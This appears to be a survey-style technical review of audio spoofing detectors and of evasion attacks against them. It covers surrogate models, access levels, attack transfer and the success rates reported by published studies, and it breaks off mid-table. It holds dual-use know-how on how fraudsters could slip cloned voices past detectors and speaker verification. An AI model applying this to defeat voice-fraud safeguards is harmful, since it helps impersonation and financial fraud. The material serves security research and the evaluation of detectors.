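# Predicting an audio spoofing detector's decisions: surrogate models and attacks with limited access

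## Synthetic speech, the detectors that look for it, and how errors are counted

Audio spoofing detection is the task of deciding whether recorded speech came from a person or a machine. Researchers call a program that does this a detector, an anti-spoofing system or a countermeasure. The label "bona fide" means speech that really came from a person, and "spoof" means synthesised, converted or replayed speech presented as genuine.

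Attackers often cannot look inside a detector. They may instead train a second model, a surrogate, to predict the detector's decisions, and then search for synthetic clips that the surrogate labels bona fide. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What You Read Isn't What You Hear*, trained predictors of this kind on a few measured quantities, such as the change in a clip's length after an edit to its transcript. The best predictor reached an F1 score, a measure that combines two kinds of error, of 76.5%. The researchers inferred that attackers with limited access to a detector could use such predictions to build attacks, but they did not test such an attack.

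### How a transcript becomes a voice

A text-to-speech system turns written text into a waveform. In many systems, one neural network first predicts an intermediate description of the sound, typically a spectrogram, which shows the energy at each frequency over time. A second network, the vocoder, then turns that description into audio. Some newer systems instead predict a sequence of codes, much as a language model predicts words, and a decoder converts the codes into sound. In both designs, the transcript affects timing and pitch, so changing one word can also alter other parts of the audio.

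Voice cloning also uses a sample of the voice to imitate. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this with Qwen3-TTS, a recent open speech model. The user can supply a reference clip with its transcript, and the model continues in that voice, or supply only a numerical summary of the speaker. Voice conversion, a related technique, changes existing speech so that it resembles another person's voice. None of this takes much computing time. Nguyen and colleagues report that the small open model Kokoro generates 10,000 clips in 832 seconds on one graphics processor.

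Fraudsters have used cloned voices for years. In 2019, they used one to persuade a British energy executive to transfer €220,000 (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*). Detectors are useful wherever a voice serves as evidence of who is speaking. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of telephone banking, call centres and a voice-operated lock on a warehouse door. Journalists and platforms can also run a detector on a recording already in circulation.

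In banking and call centres, the detector usually works beside a speaker verification system, which tests whether a voice belongs to the person the caller claims to be. At enrolment, the verification system converts several samples of the customer's speech into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers computed so that similar voices get similar lists. When someone calls, it computes a new embedding and accepts the caller if the similarity between the two embeddings exceeds a threshold.

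A good voice clone imitates the traits that speaker verification compares. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) found in *ASVspoof 5* that a verification system with an error rate of about 5% on impostors speaking in their natural voices made far more errors when the impostors used synthetic speech. If a thief calls in his own natural voice, a spoofing detector should label the speech bona fide, so only speaker verification can reject him.

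### One clip on its way through a detector

Suppose a call centre records ten seconds of speech and passes the recording to AASIST, an open detector introduced in *AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021). The recording is a waveform, a series of 16,000 numbers per second. AASIST takes 64,600 of them, or about four seconds of speech. The standard set-up cuts off the rest, so about six seconds of the call don't affect the result.

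AASIST uses an encoder to convert the waveform into a grid of features across frequency and time. It then builds two graphs, or networks of nodes, from this grid, one for frequency bands and one for stretches of time. Jung and colleagues chose this design because the traces left by synthesis may sit in a particular band or at a particular moment. Attention layers compute how strongly each pair of nodes should influence each other, and pooling layers discard the nodes with the lowest weights. The model combines the remaining nodes into one embedding for the whole utterance, which is used to distinguish human speech from synthetic speech rather than to tell speakers apart, as in speaker verification.

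A final layer reduces the embedding to two numbers, one for each label, and the software derives a score from them. In the field's main challenges, a higher score conventionally means stronger support for bona fide. The software then labels a clip bona fide if its score is above a threshold and spoof if it is below. Baroudi and colleagues ran AASIST so that the larger of the two outputs decided the label, which is equivalent to a threshold of 50% on the bona fide probability. An operator can choose a stricter or looser threshold. Some services return the score to the user and others return only the label, which matters to an attacker.

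*SpAArSIST* (2026) describes a newer variant of this path, in which the encoder is a large network that has first learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings. The AASIST graphs then work on the encoder's output.

### The open detectors and the datasets behind them

RawNet2 is an older design whose encoder AASIST borrows. *End-to-end anti-spoofing with RawNet2* (Tak, Patino and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which a bank of fixed filters processes the raw waveform, further layers extract features frame by frame, and a recurrent layer condenses them into 1,024 numbers before the two-way output.

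Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *CLAD* that simple audio edits make standard detectors accept many more spoofs. One form of fading raised the share of spoofs that AASIST accepted from 0.83% to about 31%. Their method, also called CLAD, trains an encoder to give a clip nearly the same embedding before and after such edits. When they applied it to an AASIST encoder, the share accepted under the same fading was 0.80%.

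Nguyen and colleagues tested RawNet2, CLAD and a third open detector, which they call "AASIST-2". This detector dates from 2022 and puts a pretrained speech encoder, wav2vec 2.0, in front of the AASIST graphs. Results for the original AASIST do not apply to it.

Most open detectors were trained on the synthetic-speech part of ASVspoof 2019, a dataset from a series of public challenges. Wang and colleagues drew its genuine speech from 107 English speakers in a sound-treated room. The training portion holds 2,580 genuine clips and 22,800 spoofs from six synthesis and conversion algorithms. The evaluation portion, which is the standard test, holds 63,882 spoofs from thirteen algorithms. Eleven of these do not appear in training, but the genuine speech in both portions comes from the same recording project.

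ASVspoof 5, the 2024 edition, is harder by design. Its organisers used audiobook recordings that about 2,000 volunteers made on varied equipment, and they passed many of the test clips through telephone or music compression. They assigned eight of the 32 attack algorithms to training, eight others to development and the remaining sixteen to evaluation. Contributors tuned many of the later attacks against stand-in detectors that the organisers provided.

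### Counting errors

We can define the usual measures with an invented test set of 40 bona fide clips and 60 spoofs. A detector labels all 100 clips as follows.

| | Labelled bona fide | Labelled spoof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bona fide clips | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Spoofs | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of spoofs that the detector accepts, here 6 of 60, or 10%. The false rejection rate is the share of bona fide clips that it rejects, here 4 of 40, or 10%. "False alarm" is best avoided because the ASVspoof 5 organisers use it for an accepted spoof, while Baroudi and colleagues use it for a rejected bona fide clip.

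Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. A stricter threshold might let only 3 spoofs through (5%) but reject 10 genuine speakers (25%), while a looser one might reject only 2 genuine speakers (5%) but let 12 spoofs through (20%). The equal error rate is the rate at the threshold where the two are equal, which is 10% in the table. Random guessing gives 50%. Researchers like this measure because they do not have to choose a threshold, but finding the point of equal error requires knowing whether each clip is genuine, which an operator handling live calls does not know.

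Precision and recall are calculated for one label at a time. For bona fide, precision is the share of clips labelled bona fide that are genuine, 36 of 42, or 85.7%. Recall is the share of genuine clips that receive the label, 36 of 40, or 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 87.8% here. For the spoof label, the same table gives a precision of 93.1%, a recall of 90% and an F1 of 91.5%, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing which label it describes. Researchers grade a surrogate with the same formulas but treat the target detector's decision as the right answer, even where the detector is wrong.

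A detector can score well on one measure and still be bad. In one benchmark, a commercial product that Nguyen and colleagues tested labelled most clips as spoofs. It caught 95.3% of the spoofs but gave the bona fide label to only 28.1% of the genuine clips.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of cases that belong to the class in question. Suppose the detector in the table handles 1,000 calls, 50 of them spoofs. With the same 10% error rates, it flags 45 spoofs and 95 genuine calls, and its precision for the spoof label falls from 93.1% to 32%.

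Wang and colleagues accounted for such considerations in the main measure of ASVspoof 5. They assumed that 5% of clips are spoofs and counted accepting a spoof as ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine speaker. The resulting weighted error is 1.9 times the false rejection rate plus the false acceptance rate, which is 0.29 for the invented detector and 1 for a detector that accepts every clip.

The challenge results show how much a detector's performance depends on its threshold. The best entry had an equal error rate of 2.59% and a cost of only 0.075 at its ideal threshold. At the threshold that follows from the organisers' assumptions, its cost was 1, because all its scores were above that threshold and every spoof passed. The scores ranked the clips well but were on the wrong scale. A buyer therefore can't assume from a low equal error rate that a product's factory setting works.

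Two further measures describe attacks. In the invented set, the detector catches 54 of 60 spoofs before any attack, an original accuracy of 90%. An attacker then alters those 54 spoofs, and 27 of them pass. The attack success rate is the share of previously caught spoofs that pass after the attack, here 27 of 54, or 50%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all tested spoofs that the detector still catches, here 27 of 60, or 45%. The attack success rate equals the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy (45/90). Neither measure includes genuine speech, so a detector that labels everything as spoof would look invulnerable.

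### Familiar and unfamiliar synthesis

Detectors have little room left to improve on ASVspoof 2019. *DetectZoo* (2026) benchmarked six detectors on a subset of about 1,000 clips, and each had a greater than 97.8% chance of scoring a random bona fide clip higher than a random spoof.

Performance elsewhere varies enormously. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, compiled equal error rates for 29 systems on several test sets. Among the sets are In-the-Wild, a collection of English recordings made outside the laboratory, and ADD 2022, a Mandarin challenge. Four of the systems show the range (equal error rates in per cent):

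| System | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | ADD 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.83 | 43.01 | 51.06 |
| AASIST with wav2vec 2.0 | 0.22 | 11.20 | 31.05 |
| MoLEx | 0.28 | 0.03 | 31.94 |
| Cui and colleagues' largest model | 0.93 | 3.14 | 1.87 |

AASIST falls from near-perfect accuracy to roughly chance. The model by Cui and colleagues, built on the speech recogniser Whisper, averages a 1.51% error rate over five test sets. A smaller version reached 0.53% on spoofs from commercial speech services that were absent from its training data. The model's broader training data probably explains much of this, since it contained more than 600,000 spoofs, compared with 22,800 in ASVspoof 2019.

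However, the comparison is loose because Cui and colleagues took 25 of the 29 rows from a public leaderboard of systems trained on different and sometimes undisclosed data. At least one row seems to be wrong or to refer to a different version of the model. It lists RawNet2 at 33.04% on ASVspoof 2019, whereas Tak and colleagues reported 4.66% for one of their versions and Wu and colleagues measured 4.60% with the published weights.

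The test sets are also several years old. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that the common benchmarks contain no speech generated by the systems of 2024 and 2025. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that detection collapsed on newer kinds of generator, and attributes this to training on vocoder output, which makes a detector rely on a narrow set of spectral cues.

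Baroudi and colleagues ran the published AASIST, unchanged, on current voice clones. It caught 86% to 91% of clones from XTTS-v2, an older system. For Qwen3-TTS, they tested two cloning methods on four kinds of speech, and in seven of the eight combinations AASIST flagged the clones no more often than the genuine recordings. On recorded meetings, it caught 1% of the clones from one method and rejected 17% of the real speakers. On air-traffic radio, it labelled 99% of the genuine transmissions as spoofed, which Baroudi and colleagues attribute to the noisy, narrow-band channel.

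## What the attacker can see: white-box, grey-box and black-box access

Anyone can download the AASIST detector and inspect all its parameters, but when a detector runs on a bank's servers, a caller may learn only whether the call went through. Researchers call these levels of access white-box, grey-box and black-box, but they define the terms differently. Nguyen and colleagues inferred from their predictors that grey-box and black-box attacks were possible, and what that means depends on how one defines those terms.

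### The three levels

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines these levels of access in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, its architecture (how its layers fit together) and its hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training). When it discusses evasion attacks, which alter an input to change its label, NIST also lists the parameters, the numbers that the model learns. Few outsiders know this much about a commercial product. NIST's main reason for studying white-box attacks is to test systems against the worst attacker they could face.

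A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it inputs and read its predictions. Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. The attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or know both but not the training data. Other common assumptions are that the attacker has data with the same distribution as the training data and knows which features the system extracts.

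NIST classifies what an attacker knows about a model separately from the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions, which it lists as a capability alongside others such as control over the training data. Two attackers may know equally little about a detector's design, while one can send it a thousand clips and the other can send none.

The parameters let an attacker compute the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each number in the waveform would affect the score, in one calculation for the whole clip. Projected gradient descent, a standard white-box method, takes repeated small steps in the direction the gradient indicates and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. Without the parameters, an attacker has to estimate that direction from the detector's outputs or compute it on a surrogate.

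Parts of an attack remain difficult even with full access to the detector. *MixedTruth* (2026) reports white-box attacks on two audio detectors, with 4,000 attempts for each combination of detector, method and limit on the change to the audio. In these attacks, changing the detector's decision was much easier than doing so while preserving the words, the speaker's identity and the signal quality.

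### What each kind of access provides

The three labels combine several things that an attacker may or may not have. The table lists them separately and gives the access level that follows from NIST's definitions.

| The attacker has | What this allows | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, architecture and training data | Exact gradients, and full knowledge of how the detector learned | White-box |
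| Parameters and architecture only | Exact gradients | Grey-box |
| Architecture only | A surrogate of the same design | Grey-box |
| Data distributed like the training data | A surrogate that learns from similar examples | Grey-box |
| The detector's features or embeddings | Comparison of clips in the terms the detector uses | Grey-box |
| Scores from queries | A measure of whether each change helped | Black-box |
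| Labels from queries | Knowledge of which clips pass | Black-box |
| No queries | Only attacks developed on other models | Black-box |

Embeddings fit NIST's example of a known feature representation, although NIST does not mention them in this context. Some detectors compute embeddings with a public speech encoder such as wav2vec 2.0. An attacker who knows which encoder a detector uses can compute them too, without seeing the rest of the detector. If the developers adjusted the encoder during training, the attacker's embeddings will only roughly match the detector's.

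A score gives an attacker more information than a label alone. Suppose a service accepts clips that score above 0.50, and a spoof scores 0.20. The attacker tries two edits. The first raises the score to 0.31, and the second lowers it to 0.12. An attacker who sees the scores keeps the first edit and builds on it. If the service returns only labels, it labels all three clips "spoof", and the attacker can't tell which edit helped.

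Labels can still guide a search if the attacker starts with an input that already receives the desired label. NIST describes one such method, the Boundary Attack, which gradually moves this input towards the one the attacker wants to pass. It explores the border between two labels, where each answer is informative, by taking random steps and rejecting any that lose the desired label.

The number of queries also matters. In their survey of threats to voice authentication, Kamel and colleagues note that making many queries increases the chance that rate limits or monitoring will expose an attack. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks on machine-learning classifiers in general typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A bank would almost certainly notice a thousand calls to one account, though the same number of uploads to a web service might attract little attention.

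If a bank combines a spoofing detector with speaker verification and returns a single answer, an attacker doesn't know which of the two rejected a clip. A surrogate trained on those answers would imitate the combined system, including rejections unrelated to spoofing.

### One label, several meanings

Sources disagree most clearly about how to classify an attacker who sees the system's confidence scores. The survey by Kamel and colleagues calls this attacker grey-box and reserves "black-box" for one who sees only acceptance or rejection. NIST classes both attackers as black-box. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (Kamel and Sood, 2025) does the same, although the same four researchers wrote it and the survey. It uses "grey-box" to mean partial knowledge of the system's internals, such as its architecture or features.

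The line between grey-box and black-box access is also unclear for training data. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, counts access to similar training data as grey-box, as NIST does for identically distributed data. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) allows a black-box attacker to know something about the kind of data and the type of architecture. Anyone attacking a voice detector already knows that it processes speech, so knowing the kind of data adds little, but knowing the type of architecture could help considerably in choosing a surrogate.

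The two surveys also describe cases that don't fit NIST's levels well. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* defines white-box access as complete knowledge of architecture and parameters, so a detector with public weights and secret training data would be white-box there but grey-box under NIST's definition, even though its gradients are the same. The survey of face verification adds a "semi-white box" level, in which the attacker trains a generator to produce deceptive inputs with full access to the target, then uses it without that access. The second stage alone would look like a black-box attack.

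NIST's wording usefully separates what the attacker knows from what the system returns. An attacker can learn a lot about a particular clip from its scores, but not how the detector works. Calling score access black-box is therefore reasonable, as long as the study also states that the attacker had scores.

### When the surrogate shares the target's training data

In a common experiment, researchers train two detectors with different architectures on the same dataset. They use the gradients of one, the surrogate, to make deceptive clips, then test the clips on the other, the target. Researchers have described such attacks as black-box because the attacker hasn't seen the target's parameters or architecture.

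Kassis and Hengartner (2021), in *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, objected that this was a "relaxed black-box setting". Models trained on the same examples will probably pick up similar cues, so a clip that fools one is more likely to fool the other. Real attackers typically don't have the target's training set, and Kassis and Hengartner expected transfer to fall significantly without it.

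The objection is correct under NIST's definitions, which count access as grey-box even if the attacker only has data distributed identically to the training data. Whether it is realistic to assume the attacker has such data depends on the target. Most open detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, which anyone can download, and an attacker could reasonably guess that a small vendor used it too. Similar data would be harder to get if the target were a bank that trained its detector on its own recorded calls.

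Kassis and Hengartner gave their own attacker less access. The attacker does not know the target's architecture and has none of the speakers or utterances used to train it, but can use the same synthesis and conversion algorithms that produced its training spoofs. They justified access to these algorithms by noting that the leading ones are in common use, and reported in an appendix that knowing the algorithms did not make the attacker more powerful.

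However, their experiments relied mainly on ASVspoof 2019, whose portions have no speakers in common but come from the same recording project. A surrogate trained on one portion is therefore trained on speech similar to that in another. This gives the attacker less than access to the whole training set would, but it is still closer to NIST's grey-box example than to a case where the attacker must guess what data the target was trained on.

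*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026), a benchmark for image detectors, sorted attacks by whether attacker and defender shared a dataset and an architecture. All the surrogate and target models were trained on FaceForensics++, and only the test images changed in the "cross-dataset" cases. Projected gradient descent succeeded 99.6% of the time when attacker and defender shared both, 89.8% when only the architecture differed, and 66.7% when both differed. The 66.7% figure therefore does not show what happens when an attacker lacks the target's training data.

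The attacker in Kassis and Hengartner's study also needs a way to deliver the clip, which the three labels don't cover. In one scenario, the attacker uses a modified phone to feed audio into a banking app, bypassing the microphone. In the other, the attacker phones the bank, and the network distorts the clip. Kamel and Sood criticise a later attack by the same pair for relying on a modified phone, because financial apps often block such devices.

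### Scores and labels in the SMIA study

The attacker in the SMIA study knows nothing about the target's design but can submit audio repeatedly. The attacker first clones the victim's voice from at least ten seconds of their speech. A search program then alters the cloned clip, submits it, and uses the system's response to choose the next alteration. Kamel and Sood consider one setting where the system returns a continuous score and a label, and another where it returns only the label.

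When the detector returns a score, the program favours the kinds of alteration that have scored well so far. When it returns only a label, the program records a failure as 0 and a success as 1, and stops at the first success. Every earlier attempt has therefore scored 0, which gives the program no basis for preferring one alteration to another. By the researchers' own formula, the label-only attack amounts to trying varied alterations until one passes, which may still work if many would pass.

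The program makes up to 100 attempts with each of three variants of the attack, or 300 in total, well below NIST's general figure of 1,000.

They state that the method is effective in both settings but do not report separate success rates for each. The table gives their combined success rates (in per cent) on ASVspoof 2019 for three open detectors, first alone and then alongside one of two open speaker verification models.

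| Detector | Alone | With X-Vectors | With DeepSpeaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 96.3 | 97 | 59 |
| RawGAT-ST | 95 | 93 | 71 |
| RawPC-Darts | 87 | 82 | 30 |

Kamel and Sood tested the detectors alone on 650 spoofs and the combined systems on 150. Adding DeepSpeaker made the attack considerably harder. They attribute a similar drop in success on another dataset to the fact that alterations strong enough to deceive RawPC-Darts also damaged the traits that identify the speaker.

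Most of these figures probably come from the setting with scores, which Kamel and Sood call the primary scenario and which open detectors support. They also report a 98% success rate against Microsoft's Azure speaker verification service, a result more clearly tied to this setting because they name the service as an example of a system that returns both a score and a label. But Azure's service checks who is speaking, so the result does not show how well scores help an attacker against a commercial spoofing detector. They give no separate figure for their label-only claim, so the study does not measure the benefit of withholding scores.

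Kamel and Sood's success rates also need care because a clip counts as a success if it passes once, even after many failures. Unlike the attack success rate defined earlier, these rates can include clones that would have passed without alteration.

### Attacks without feedback

Some researchers use "black-box" for attackers who receive no answers from the target detector. *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets out a strict version for image detectors. The attacker has full access to three surrogates but does not know the target's architecture, parameters or gradients, and never queries the target while making, combining or choosing the altered images. The researchers submit the final image to the target once, only to record the result.

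*ARMOR++* criticises an earlier system, ARMOR, for including the target's output in the formula used to select candidates. Even limited use of that output changes the attack. If a researcher tests fifty clips on the target and reports that the best one passed, an attacker would need the same fifty queries to find it. The rule in *ARMOR++* prevents this but does not cover the target's training data, so an attack could satisfy the rule and still face the objection Kassis and Hengartner raised.

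"Black-box" can also describe a method rather than the attacker's access. *SARA* (2026) reuses the transcript attack of Nguyen and colleagues on audio language models and calls the attack's word-replacement program, TextFooler, black-box. TextFooler swaps words for synonyms to reduce a classifier's accuracy and needs only the classifier's output. If the detector is open, an attacker could also download its parameters. TextFooler doesn't use them, so its success gives a lower bound on what an attacker could do.

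The access an attacker needs for a feature-based predictor depends on where its training labels come from. If the labels are the target's decisions, the attacker must first send the target enough clips to train the predictor. If they come from another detector, the attacker doesn't need to query the target but has to rely on the two detectors making similar decisions. Any feature computed from the target's scores or embeddings also requires access to them.

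The table below lists the main studies and the access each assumed. The last column applies NIST's definitions, so its labels sometimes differ from the researchers' own.

| Study | Knowledge of the target | Answers from the target | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MixedTruth*, audio detectors | Complete | Unrestricted | White-box |
| Serrano and colleagues, image detectors | Training dataset, and in some cases the architecture | None needed | White-box or grey-box |
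| Kassis and Hengartner, audio detectors with speaker verification | Spoofing algorithms and similar speech data | None while making the clips | Between grey-box and black-box |
| Kamel and Sood, audio detectors and speaker verification | None | Score and label, or label only, for up to 300 queries | Black-box |
| Nguyen and colleagues, transcript attack | None needed | Output that guides the choice of words | Black-box |
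| Nguyen and colleagues, inferred attack with a predictor (not run) | Depends on the measured quantities | Labels for training, unless another detector supplies them | Grey-box or black-box |
| Korgialas and colleagues, image detectors | No architecture or parameters | None | Black-box |

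## Surrogate models: what they copy and how far attacks built on them carry over

An attack built on a surrogate works only if the target responds to the clip much as the surrogate did. Researchers call it transfer when an input made to deceive one detector also deceives another. In published tests with speech, transfer rates range from almost zero to more than 98%, and much of that variation comes from the choice of surrogate, target and test recordings.

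### Three kinds of surrogate

An attacker can train a detector on public recordings, or download one, without contacting the target. This independent substitute learns from true labels rather than the target's outputs, so it resembles the target only because both learned the same task. The attacker prepares the clip offline and submits it once. Serrano and colleagues concentrate on such attacks because they think attacks that need many queries are often infeasible in practice.

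An attacker who can make enough queries can instead train a copy of the target by sending it a large set of clips, recording its answers and training a detector to reproduce them, including the mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that attackers could copy models behind online prediction services. In 2017, Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute on a target's answers and used it to make deceptive inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) described Papernot's method for speech researchers, but its own experiments used substitutes trained independently of the target.

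Independent substitutes and copies both take audio as input, so both are substitute detectors, and both give the attacker gradients for altering the waveform.

A feature-based predictor, such as those that Nguyen and colleagues trained, takes only a few engineered features. It treats two clips alike if they match on those features, even if they sound different. It can't show the attacker which parts of a waveform to change, so the attacker can only use it to select clips. The attacker generates many synthetic clips, measures their features and submits the ones that the predictor labels bona fide.

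### Fidelity

Let f(x) be the label that the target gives a clip x, g(x) the surrogate's label and y(x) the true one. The surrogate's fidelity over a distribution D of clips is the probability that it agrees with the target on a clip drawn from D. Its accuracy is the probability that it gives the true label:

fidelity = P(g(x) = f(x)) and accuracy = P(g(x) = y(x)), with x drawn from D.

The commercial product described earlier, which labelled 95.3% of the spoofs and 71.9% of the genuine clips as spoofs, shows how far fidelity and accuracy can diverge. On a set with equal numbers of each, a perfect detector would agree with the product on only 61.7% of clips. A program that labels everything as spoof would reach a fidelity of 83.6%, although its accuracy is 50%. It would also be useless to an attacker, because it never predicts that a clip will pass. The attacker needs to know how often the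 surrogate is right when it predicts bona fide, which is its precision for that label.

Two accurate detectors must agree on most ordinary clips, because with only two labels they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If their error rates are a and b (which add up to less than 1), they agree on a share of clips between 1 − (a + b) and 1 − |a − b|. Two detectors with error rates of 10% could agree on anywhere from 80% of clips, if they have no mistakes in common, to 100%, if they make all the same ones. Attackers depend on the shared mistakes, which can't be worked out from the error rates alone.

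Fidelity also depends on D. Two detectors that are nearly perfect on ASVspoof 2019 agree on almost all of its clips but may still disagree widely on telephone speech. An attack also changes the distribution, since it produces clips that the surrogate labels bona fide. Fidelity on those clips is the share that the target also labels bona fide, which is the success rate of the transferred attack. High fidelity on unaltered speech doesn't guarantee a high success rate.

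### Why attacks transfer and why they fail

In an invented example, two detectors each add up the strength of two cues and label a clip spoof if the total is at least 1. The surrogate measures high-frequency buzz and unnaturally regular pitch, while the target measures the same buzz and abrupt silences. A synthetic clip has a strength of 0.8 on all three cues, so both detectors give it a total of 1.6 and label it spoof.

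The attacker lowers the buzz and the pitch regularity by 0.4 each. The surrogate's total falls to 0.8 and the clip passes, but the target's total is still 1.2 because the silences are unchanged. If the attacker lowers both by 0.7, the target's total falls to 0.9 and the clip passes the target too. Going well past the surrogate's threshold helps the attack carry over, but it requires a larger change to the audio. If the attacker lowers only the pitch regularity, by 0.7, the clip passes the surrogate but the target's total stays at 1.6. Researchers call this last kind of failure overfitting to the surrogate.

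Detectors learn their cues from data, so two detectors trained on the same spoofs will often rely on the same cues. *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?* (2024) supports this in part. On audio similar to the training data, its black-box attacks transferred much better than its white-box attacks. The paper's explanation is that the detectors have similar decision boundaries on such data and that the black-box attacks tended to change the audio more.

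Transfer also depends on how well the target handles the audio. In the same experiments, RawNet2 was extremely vulnerable to every attack on WaveFake, a dataset unlike its training data. AASIST and its light version, AASIST-L, were weaker than the other two detectors on In-the-Wild. If a detector already has trouble classifying a recording, a small change to the audio may be enough to change its label. A high transfer rate therefore doesn't prove that the surrogate and the target rely on the same cues.

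Similar training data doesn't guarantee transfer either. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested attacks on programs that remove noise from speech. Inaudible changes that ruined one program's output had almost no effect on others, and they did not transfer even between three published versions of the same model, Demucs. Attacks built on several similar models lowered the quality of an unseen model's output but did not make it unintelligible. Making speech unintelligible is harder than switching a detector's decision between two labels, which probably partly explains the contrast with the results for spoofing detectors.

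### The first attacks on speech detectors

Liu and colleagues trained three detectors on the training portion of ASVspoof 2019. Two were light convolutional networks (LCNNs), with about 10 million and 0.5 million parameters. The third, SENet12, had a different architecture and about 0.5 million parameters. Attacks transferred between all three. Those built on the large LCNN did more damage to the small LCNN than to SENet12, and the researchers concluded that attacks transfer more easily between similar architectures. The large LCNN was also a better surrogate for the two small models than they were for it.

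All three models had learned from the same clips, so the experiment did not test an attacker who lacks the target's training data. Kassis and Hengartner trained surrogates and targets on separate portions of the dataset. They altered 20,000 spoofs and counted an attack as successful only if the clip passed both the target detector and a speaker verification system. The table gives the highest success rate, in per cent, for each pair of detectors across four limits on the size of the change. "LCNN full" and "LCNN half" are two versions of the same design.

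| Surrogate | Target | Unaltered spoofs | Attack using the surrogate detector | Attack that also uses a surrogate speaker verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN half | LCNN full | 1.5 | 6.9 | 12.2 |
| SENet | LCNN full | 1.5 | 22.7 | 34.1 |
| LCNN full | LCNN half | 3.9 | 24.4 | 37.3 |
| SENet | LCNN half | 3.9 | 52.2 | 73.5 |
| LCNN full | SENet | 3.6 | 61.8 | 91.5 |
| LCNN half | SENet | 3.6 | 66.6 | 86.8 |

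In these results, SENet was a better surrogate for each LCNN target than the other LCNN was, which contradicts the idea that attacks transfer best between similar architectures. The choice of target made the largest difference. SENet was easy to deceive with attacks built on either surrogate, while the full LCNN was hard to deceive with attacks built on either.

The study's highest figure, 93.57%, isn't in the table because that attack used no surrogate detector. It used only a surrogate speaker verification model and one genuine recording of the victim, and changed the spoof until the model scored it as more similar to that recording. Kassis and Hengartner suggest that this also removes some traces of synthesis. The same method reached at most 11.6% against the full LCNN.

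Choosing the best limit also overstates the results, since an attacker with no access to the target would not know which limit to use. Larger changes sometimes made the attack less successful. With LCNN half as the surrogate and LCNN full as the target, the combined attack's success rate fell from 12.2% at the smallest limit to 3.1% at the largest, although it deceived the surrogate every time. The extra changes evidently exploited quirks of the surrogate.

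Kassis and Hengartner also pointed out that an attacker who alters a spectrogram instead of the waveform has to turn it back into audio, which can add new traces of synthesis. When they sent the rebuilt audio to a different detector, at most about 10.5% of clips passed, compared with 4% to 8% of unaltered spoofs. They suspected that earlier studies had reported high success because the researchers fed altered spectrograms directly to the target. Liu and colleagues, however, describe rebuilding the audio before testing it.

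*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (2022) attributes the good transfer of attacks between LCNN and SpecRNet to the models' similar size. Attacks on SpecRNet raised LCNN's average equal error rate to 20%, and attacks on LCNN raised SpecRNet's to 32%. Attacks transferred poorly between RawNet3 and either model. The size explanation doesn't fit the results of Liu and colleagues, whose best surrogate was about twenty times larger than its targets.

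The form of the input may matter more than size. Unlike the RawNet models, many detectors first calculate a spectrogram. In *BIM-Based Adversarial Attacks Against Speech Deepfake Detectors* (2025), researchers at the Politecnico di Milano used two spectrogram-based detectors as surrogates and tested the altered clips on LCNN and RawNet2. They report that waveform attacks raised error rates on unseen detectors by 10% to 20%, except on RawNet2, where the error rate barely changed. RawNet2 was still the hardest to deceive when they built attacks on it and two other detectors at once.

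RawNet2's resistance to attacks seems to depend on whether the audio is like its training data. The Milan experiments used ASVspoof 2019, the dataset it was trained on, but *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?* tested it on WaveFake and found it vulnerable to every attack.

### Higher success rates on narrow tests

In *DoubleDeceiver* (2023), Zhang, Xu and colleagues reported much higher transfer against a detector combined with speaker verification. The attacker never queries the target. A text-to-speech system first imitates the victim's voice from a short recording. The attacker then alters this speech using the combined gradients of two surrogates, one for the detector and one for the speaker verifier. The researchers cloned 40 speakers and made 100 clips of each.

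The target detector, ResNet-OC, accepted only 0.1% of these clips before the attack. After the smallest change tested, an average of 69% passed the whole system. At that level, the speech was roughly 400 to 500 times as powerful as the added noise. The best result, 98.3%, came with the largest change, which left the speech only about 25 times as powerful as the noise. Such noise would probably be audible, but the study did not include a listening test.

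The choice of surrogate again affected attack success. At the smallest change, success averaged 78% with LCNN as the surrogate and 60% with AASIST, but this gap mostly disappeared with larger changes. AASIST was the more accurate detector, with an equal error rate of 2.65% on ASVspoof 2019 against 6.34% for LCNN, so a surrogate's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness.

The study's main weakness is that Zhang and colleagues varied the speaker verification model four ways but used only one target detector, ResNet-OC. All the detectors are open models that researchers use with ASVspoof 2019, so the surrogates and the target were probably trained on the same recordings.

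Farooq, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, trained a generator to produce the altered clips, using a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. They reported results at three levels of access:

| Access | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 98% | 26% |
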